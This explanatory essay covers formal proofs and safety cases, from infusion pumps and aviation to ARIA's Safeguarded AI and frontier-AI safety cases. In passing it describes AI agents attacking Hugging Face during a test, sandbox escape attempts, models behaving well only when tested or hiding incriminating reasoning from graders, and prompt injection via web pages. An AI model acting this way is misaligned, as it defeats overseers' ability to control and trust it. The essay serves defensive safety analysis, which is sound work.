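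He has largely been right about how easily proofs can be produced, as the proofs about Signal's library show. His point about physics is less persuasive. Physicists may know every law that governs water and still be unable, in practice, to calculate from those laws alone how it freezes. Engineers mostly use approximations fitted to measurements, and a proof that relies on such an approximation is no more reliable than the measurements.

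Dalrymple and colleagues also respond that any AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must operate in a world that somebody can model accurately. But the AI may use a model that no human can read, and they admit that accuracy and readability may conflict. The AI's model could also be good enough for a dangerous plan, which needs to work only once, but not for a guarantee, which needs a model that is almost never wrong.

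The objections do defeat exact proofs that a robot, a molecule or a chatbot will never cause harm. What they leave standing depends on whether somebody can bound the part that nobody understands:

| Task | Exact claim that fails | Conservative claim that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | It will never injure anyone | It stops before touching anyone who moves below a stated speed |
| DNA synthesis machine | It will never make anything harmful | It refuses every sequence on a stated list of pathogens |
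| Chatbot | Its answers will never harm a reader | None that covers what readers do with its answers |

The robot does best because bodies can move only so fast. What a reader can do with an answer has no comparable limit, so if the model allows for every possible reader, only a chatbot that never answers can pass. For DNA, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* aims for more than the table allows, an AI that bounds the risk of any given sequence. Biologists don't yet know enough to make that possible for unfamiliar sequences.

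The poor record is evidence that strong physical guarantees are hard to get, but it doesn't show that a particular conservative guarantee is impossible. The ACAS X theorem is a conservative guarantee, though it assumes that the intruder aircraft flies straight.

To rely on a proof, whether its claims are conservative or exact, a buyer has to know that the synthesis machine in her laboratory matches the one described in the proof, with no altered part or hidden switch. That takes physical inspection, probably repeated, which she can't do for a chatbot on somebody else's server.

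### What ARIA set out to build

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, whose first director was Dalrymple. The plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, both in business and in safety-critical industries, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should interact with the world only through verified "gatekeepers".

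In November 2025 the programme cancelled a competition for a team that would develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for systems that act on the physical world. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* again cites the pace of progress as the reason, since it had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper is of little use against a model that anyone can run without one. Existing projects continued, including one on medicine supply chains. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

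In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and makes society's resilience the goal instead. The £18 million once meant for specialised AI now funds open-source tools that let many AI agents build models, specifications and proofs, and let people review them. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Energy grids, transport and medical devices may follow as the tools mature, but the programme ends in late 2027.

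ARIA was still looking for teams in autumn 2026. Its *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for three to six teams to build critical software components with machine-checked proofs. Other teams will then attack the components. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives the next deadline as 31 October. In 2025, Dalrymple's favourite candidate was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

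ARIA's change of plans doesn't show that guarantees about the physical world are out of reach, because ARIA made it for other reasons. But the programme has moved towards the kind of proof that already had a good record, and it no longer includes the demonstrations that were meant to persuade people of the gatekeeper idea. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities by AI safety researchers from several countries, judged that strong assurances about the most advanced AI systems were not yet possible. A verified firewall may be useful, but it wouldn't provide such assurances.

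### Proving the software around a model

A narrower approach leaves the AI model unverified and proves things about the ordinary programs that connect it to everything else. Suppose a hospital lets an AI assistant read records and change the settings of pumps. Every request q that the assistant makes first goes to a small program that applies access rules. In Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for such rules, the decision is

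allow q if at least one "permit" rule matches q and no "forbid" rule does

Amazon proved properties of this kind about a version of Cedar written in Lean. Customers run a faster version written in Rust, which Amazon tests against the Lean version on many random inputs. The proof doesn't cover the Rust code, so the hospital has to trust these tests to show that the two versions behave the same way.

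The hospital can then write a rule that the assistant may change a pump's rate only if a nurse on that patient's ward has approved the new rate. If the rule engine works and the assistant has no other route to the pumps, no prompt can make it change a rate without approval. The proof doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it still holds when the hospital installs a new model.

The rules are useless if the assistant can rewrite them, so the hospital also needs to protect the memory that holds them. A verified kernel such as seL4 can do this by keeping the assistant's process out of the rule engine's memory. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions needs similar protection for its standing instructions. An engineer could prove that only the hospital's administrators can change those instructions. Text on a malicious web page then couldn't overwrite them, though the engineer couldn't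 prove that the assistant will disbelieve what the page says.

These proofs are feasible because they concern software whose rules are written down. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with problems like these, such as securing a computer so that nobody can access it without valid credentials, before trying to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". Dalrymple and colleagues similarly propose AI chips that provably stop working outside a certain area or after a certain date.

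The rules can still permit harm. The assistant may suggest a rate that is within every limit but wrong for this patient, with a summary so convincing that the nurse approves it. Two permissions that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. If the assistant may read records and send e-mail, it can send a record to a stranger, even though each request is allowed on its own. A proof that secrets never reach outgoing mail would rule this out, but it has to track information through the whole system, including the model.

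The assistant may also harm somebody outside the hospital. If it can look up drug information on the web, an ordinary-looking series of requests could trigger an unknown bug in another organisation's database. To rule this out, the engineer would need a model of every system the assistant can reach, including the bugs its owners haven't found. She can instead permit only a few named websites, but then the assistant can't look up a drug that none of them covers.

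## Combining proofs and tests in a safety case

Manufacturer B can show the hospital a theorem, a technician's measurements of the motor, and the results of trials with nurses. None of these alone supports the conclusion that patients will be safe, so a safety case combines them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry has used them since the 1960s, and Rushby lists air traffic management, defence and railways among the other users.

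A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two, the same three parts as in the FDA's guidance. The written argument is the main difference from certification by a standard. A manufacturer who follows a standard delivers prescribed documents and test results, but the reasons these make the product safe stay mostly implicit.

### A case for the pump

Suppose the main claim is that no patient on an adult ward receives a dangerous amount of one particular drug. A short version of the case might look like this:

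| Evidence | Claim it supports | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' review of the drug | 10 mL in any 60 minutes is not dangerous for these patients | An unusually sensitive patient, or a move to a children's ward |
| Proof | The software never commands more than 9.5 mL in any 60 minutes | Unproved code that can start the motor, or an update that nobody verified |
| Motor tests | The motor pushes out at most 5% more than commanded | Wider drug cylinders, or wear that appears only after years |
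| Tests with the pump hung high above the bed | The drug moves only when the motor turns | Tubing without the valve that stops gravity flow |
| Trials with nurses | Nurses load the right concentration and set the right rate | Interruptions or tiredness that the trials left out |
| Field monitoring | The other claims stay true in use | Overdoses that staff attribute to illness |

The 10 mL limit then follows by arithmetic, since 9.5 mL plus 5% is 9.975 mL. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive in this way, so that the claims below it, if true, guarantee the claim above. Any doubt must then be about a particular claim, which somebody can examine.

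Two pieces of evidence can depend on the same mistake. Rushby gives an example with illustrative probabilities, in which the oracle, the program that decides whether each test passed, may be wrong. With a correct oracle, a correct system always passes and an incorrect one passes 5% of the time. With a bad oracle, a correct system passes 50% of the time and an incorrect one 30%, so a pass is much weaker evidence that the system is correct. If Manufacturer B wrote its oracle from the clock-hour rule, the tests would agree with the proof, and both would miss the 20 mL that the pump can deliver in two minutes. Somebody who has not seen the formal specification should therefore write the oracle from the hospital's original requirement.

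### Credit for proofs in aviation

Developers of airliner software usually follow DO-178C, a set of guidelines from 2011 that regulators accept as a route to certification. It sets objectives for verification, and more of them apply when a failure would have worse effects. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers use proofs instead of reviews or tests to meet many of these objectives, such as showing that source code meets its detailed requirements. Airbus had already used proofs on the A380 in place of some unit tests, which exercise small pieces of a program separately.

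Under DO-333, a developer can receive this credit only if the notation has an exact meaning, the method is sound, and every assumption is stated and justified. If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the result holds for the binary. Requirements-based tests normally reveal code that no requirement calls for, because that code never runs during testing. A developer who drops those tests has to find such code in another way.

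Some tests on the target computer are compulsory whatever the developer has proved. They check that the software works with the real hardware, including its interrupts, timing, memory and input devices. In the pump, such tests could reveal that the motor controller ignores a stop command that arrives too soon after a start command, a behaviour that the model of the motor may leave out. Rushby recommends deriving these tests from the formal specification and aiming them at the proof's assumptions.

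The DO-178C guidelines do not explain how meeting their objectives makes software reliable. The previous version, DO-178B, had 57 objectives for software allowed to fail once in 100,000 hours and 66 for software allowed to fail once in a billion hours, so the nine additional objectives have to make failures 10,000 times rarer.

They also concentrate on whether software meets its requirements, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby trace modern aircraft failures to errors in the requirements. Their example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow. Under DO-333, a proof that the software met those requirements would still have earned credit.

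### How a proof and a test multiply

Rushby and Bev Littlewood proposed an answer to the question of how verification produces reliability. They call software perfect if it will never fail in the way that matters, however long people use it. Verification can't measure a failure rate, but it can make perfection more likely. For the pump, with "failure" meaning an overdose in a given hour, the laws of probability give

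P(failure) = P(assumptions hold) × P(failure if they hold) + P(assumptions fail) × P(failure if they fail)

Here the assumptions include everything in the trusted base. If they all hold, the theorem rules out an overdose, so the first product is zero and

P(failure) = P(assumptions fail) × P(failure if they fail)

If the engineer puts the first factor at 0.01 and the second at 10⁻⁴ per hour, their product is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one overdose in a million hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure with tests alone would take 3 million failure-free hours, or more than three years with 100 pumps. Supporting the second factor of 10⁻⁴ per hour takes only 30,000 hours.

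The multiplication doesn't assume that the two factors are independent, because the second is conditional on the first. But the 10⁻⁴ needs evidence that applies when an assumption is false. If an assumption is false because of a hidden software fault, the test pumps had the fault too, so the 30,000 clean hours are relevant. If a supplier switches to wider cylinders next year, the tests provide no evidence about pumps with those cylinders, and the second factor could be close to 1.

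Each factor is also uncertain. Rushby reports a result by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo that the doubts about the two factors add together. If the engineer is 95% confident in the 0.01 and 95% confident in the 10⁻⁴, she can be 90% confident in the 10⁻⁶.

The average also doesn't show how the harm would be distributed. Suppose Manufacturer B sells 4,000 pumps, which together run for 17.5 million hours a year. An ordinary failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would mean about 17 or 18 overdoses every year. But because every pump has the same software, there is instead a 99% chance of no overdoses and a 1% chance of about 1,750 a year. Field monitoring is especially valuable in the first days of use, because if the fault exists and causes failures at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the fleet should produce nearly five overdoses a day. One day without any would cut the probability of such a fault from 1 in 100 to about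 1 in 12,000, provided that nurses notice overdoses. A fault that causes failures much less often could go undetected for years.

### Where the 0.01 comes from

The assumptions behind the proof either hold or don't, so the 0.01 expresses somebody's degree of belief. Rushby offers a way to read it as a frequency, as the fraction of all the software that similar engineers might have written for the same problem, and verified equally well, that would be imperfect. To support 0.01 by counting, a manufacturer would need about 300 such products with no imperfect ones, by the 3/n rule, and no manufacturer has verified that many infusion pumps.

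The engineer can make her judgement easier to challenge by dividing it up. She might allow 0.004 for a wrong specification or environment model, 0.005 for gaps between the model and the real pump, and 0.001 for a faulty proof checker. Adding these figures is safe even if the problems tend to occur together. She then has to defend each one:

- For the specification, she states claims that she knows are false and confirms that the tools refute them. She also runs the specification on examples that nurses have worked out by hand. In Rushby's experience, mistakes in writing requirements formally are the main source of error in formal verification.
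- For the gaps, she relies on tests on the real pump and a list of all unproved code that can reach the motor.
- For the checker, she has a second kernel recheck the proof.

In 2010, Rushby thought a careful assessor could justify a total of about 10⁻⁴, with 10⁻⁵ or less for the checker, though he asked why anyone should believe 10⁻⁴ and not 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵. He reported then that nobody had used a bug in a verification system to prove a false theorem. The later false disproof of the Collatz conjecture makes 10⁻⁵ look optimistic for proofs from untrusted sources. The 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in three verified systems are another reason for caution, although those systems were research prototypes, not products built to a safety standard.

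Littlewood and Rushby's reasoning also applies to a complicated program with a simple guard. An engineer can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs, because inputs that are hard for one are often hard for the other. But whether the guard is perfect doesn't depend on the input. If an unverified program requests a dangerous dose once in 1,000 requests, and there is a 0.01 chance that the guard is imperfect, a dangerous dose gets through at most once in 100,000 requests on average. The calculation requires a guard simple enough that it could plausibly be perfect. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel on a flight to London, partly because a selection system had rated a faulty computer the healthier of two and given it control.

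### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can produce apparent safety if its authors collect only evidence that supports their conclusion. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before.

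Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the loss for the British government. His Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

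The 30-year record was weak evidence because engineers had modified the aircraft during that time, including to allow refuelling in flight. The safety case made that evidence look stronger than it was. A reader of a long document listing hazards could reasonably believe that somebody had examined each one. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers in writing a safety case. Their method, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to look for reasons to doubt their own case and to record each one as a "defeater", a claim such as "gravity can move the drug while the motor is off". Before anyone approves the case, the authors must refute each defeater with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the document so that assessors can see which doubts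 the authors considered. Other people may write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe.

The method also asks how well each piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One measure, which Rushby gives for evidence E and claim C, is

P(E if C is true) − P(E if C is false)

A safe pump is certain to run for 360 hours without an overdose, but a pump that overdoses a patient once in 10,000 hours has a 96% chance of doing the same, so the measure for this test is only about 0.04. Another test requests 10 mL at 12:59 and again at 13:01. A pump that enforces the hospital's limit will always refuse the second request, and one that follows the clock-hour rule will always grant it. The measure for this test is therefore 1 as evidence against that particular fault.

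People can only write down doubts that occur to them, and a team that treats defeaters as paperwork could repeat the Nimrod mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby also base their recommendation on long experience with critical systems, not on a comparison of accident rates. Still, a rule that blocks approval until someone answers each defeater would have made it hard to leave one about leaks near hot pipes unclassified.

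### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024, researchers began to propose safety cases for the most capable ("frontier") AI models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted despite its abilities, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers use such cases to explain their decisions to develop or deploy a model.

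The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has helped write example safety cases. A 2024 template argues that a model lacks the skills for serious cyberattacks, and a 2025 sketch argues that safeguards would stop a model from stealing data even if it tried. Another 2025 example argues that a model trained through debate between AI systems would be honest, and lists unsolved research problems that the argument depends on.

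The argument from inability is the closest to ordinary testing, and it stops working as models become more capable. By August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer with such a model has to base its safety case on controls or trust instead.

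Bloomfield and Rushby object to building a safety case around a model. US regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers but never software alone, because hazards arise where people use a product. The developer of a general model doesn't know whether it will be used to write poems or set pump rates, so whoever builds the application has to do the hazard analysis. They similarly criticize the "guaranteed safe AI" proposal because it covers only three of the eight steps in their account of safety engineering. It leaves out hazard analysis, the validation of safety requirements, and the overall case, which they consider the hardest. In their 2025 paper, they advise engineers to stop trying to align models and instead build systems that use AI safely.

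Their argument works well for the pump's label reader, which has one purpose and can have a guard, but less well for harm that occurs before there is an application. For example, OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The whole-system view still applies in such cases, but the system is the laboratory, including its computers, its network and the staff who answer alarms.

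On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before they start frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the case in their performance reviews. The guidelines do not cover deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

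Some of the guidelines protect the evidence. Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which that recognition blocks a run. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to leave incriminating thoughts out. These measures address the risk that a model may behave well only when tested. The vetoes protect less well against confirmation bias, because the reviewers named in the proposal all work for the company that wants the run.

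A safety case for such a run can't reuse the pump's figure of 10⁻⁴, which was low because nurses would rarely trigger a hidden fault by accident. An agent that searches for a way out of its sandbox may find a flaw quickly, so the second factor in the formula could be close to 1. The probability that an escape attempt succeeds is then roughly the probability that the sandbox has a flaw the agent can reach. Only a proof or a very thorough attack by the developer's own testers can lower that probability.

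By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review at each stage from training to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman then proposed that companies show their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open how anyone would enforce this. Without an outside assessor, such a demonstration could fail as the Nimrod safety case did.

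### Evidence from inside a model

A safety case for an AI system could also use interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that this evidence is useful but rejects the demand that it decide whether a model may be deployed. The paper argues that an explanation is unnecessary when people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient because it doesn't show that anybody will monitor the system or withdraw it when it fails. Patients let surgeons operate without a theory of how a surgeon's brain works, and rely on examinations, supervision, liability and the power to revoke a licence.

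Their main empirical evidence is a clinical study in which researchers could detect information about hazards inside a model far more reliably than the model acted on it, with a gap of 53 percentage points. Konrad and colleagues conclude that understanding a model doesn't mean being able to correct it. But the result also supports the opposing view, since a hospital could connect the internal signal to an alarm and catch dangers that the model's answers miss. OpenAI already has a similar monitoring system, which inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security.

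The comparison with surgeons is weaker than it looks because a bad surgeon harms one patient at a time, while a fault in a model can affect every hospital that uses it on the same day. Bloomfield and Rushby also set a higher standard than Konrad and colleagues. They hold that assurance requires knowing how a system works and why it has the properties that matter, and that testing from outside gives very low confidence. The disagreement depends partly on how low the failure rate must be. A clinical trial can support a claim that a label reader misreads fewer than 1 label in 1,000, but no trial can support a claim of fewer than 1 in a billion. For the stricter claim, a hospital needs a system whose mechanism is understood, or a guard.

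Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions for deployment: a defined area of use, independent checks, monitoring, a responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawal. The weakest condition decides the result, so excellent tests can't make up for missing monitoring. Many medical products would have trouble meeting this standard. A review that Konrad and colleagues cite found a planned study of performance after release for only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the FDA.

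They concede that inspecting a model's interior is probably the most direct way to detect a hidden objective. Santos-Grueiro argues that behavioural tests can't distinguish an aligned model from one that merely complies when tested, so a safety case that claims alignment needs another kind of evidence. Interpretability can't yet provide enough of that evidence for a large model. A developer can instead make the narrower claim that the model can't reach anything dangerous, whatever its objectives. OpenAI takes roughly this approach during training, when it is least certain of a model's alignment, and relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring.
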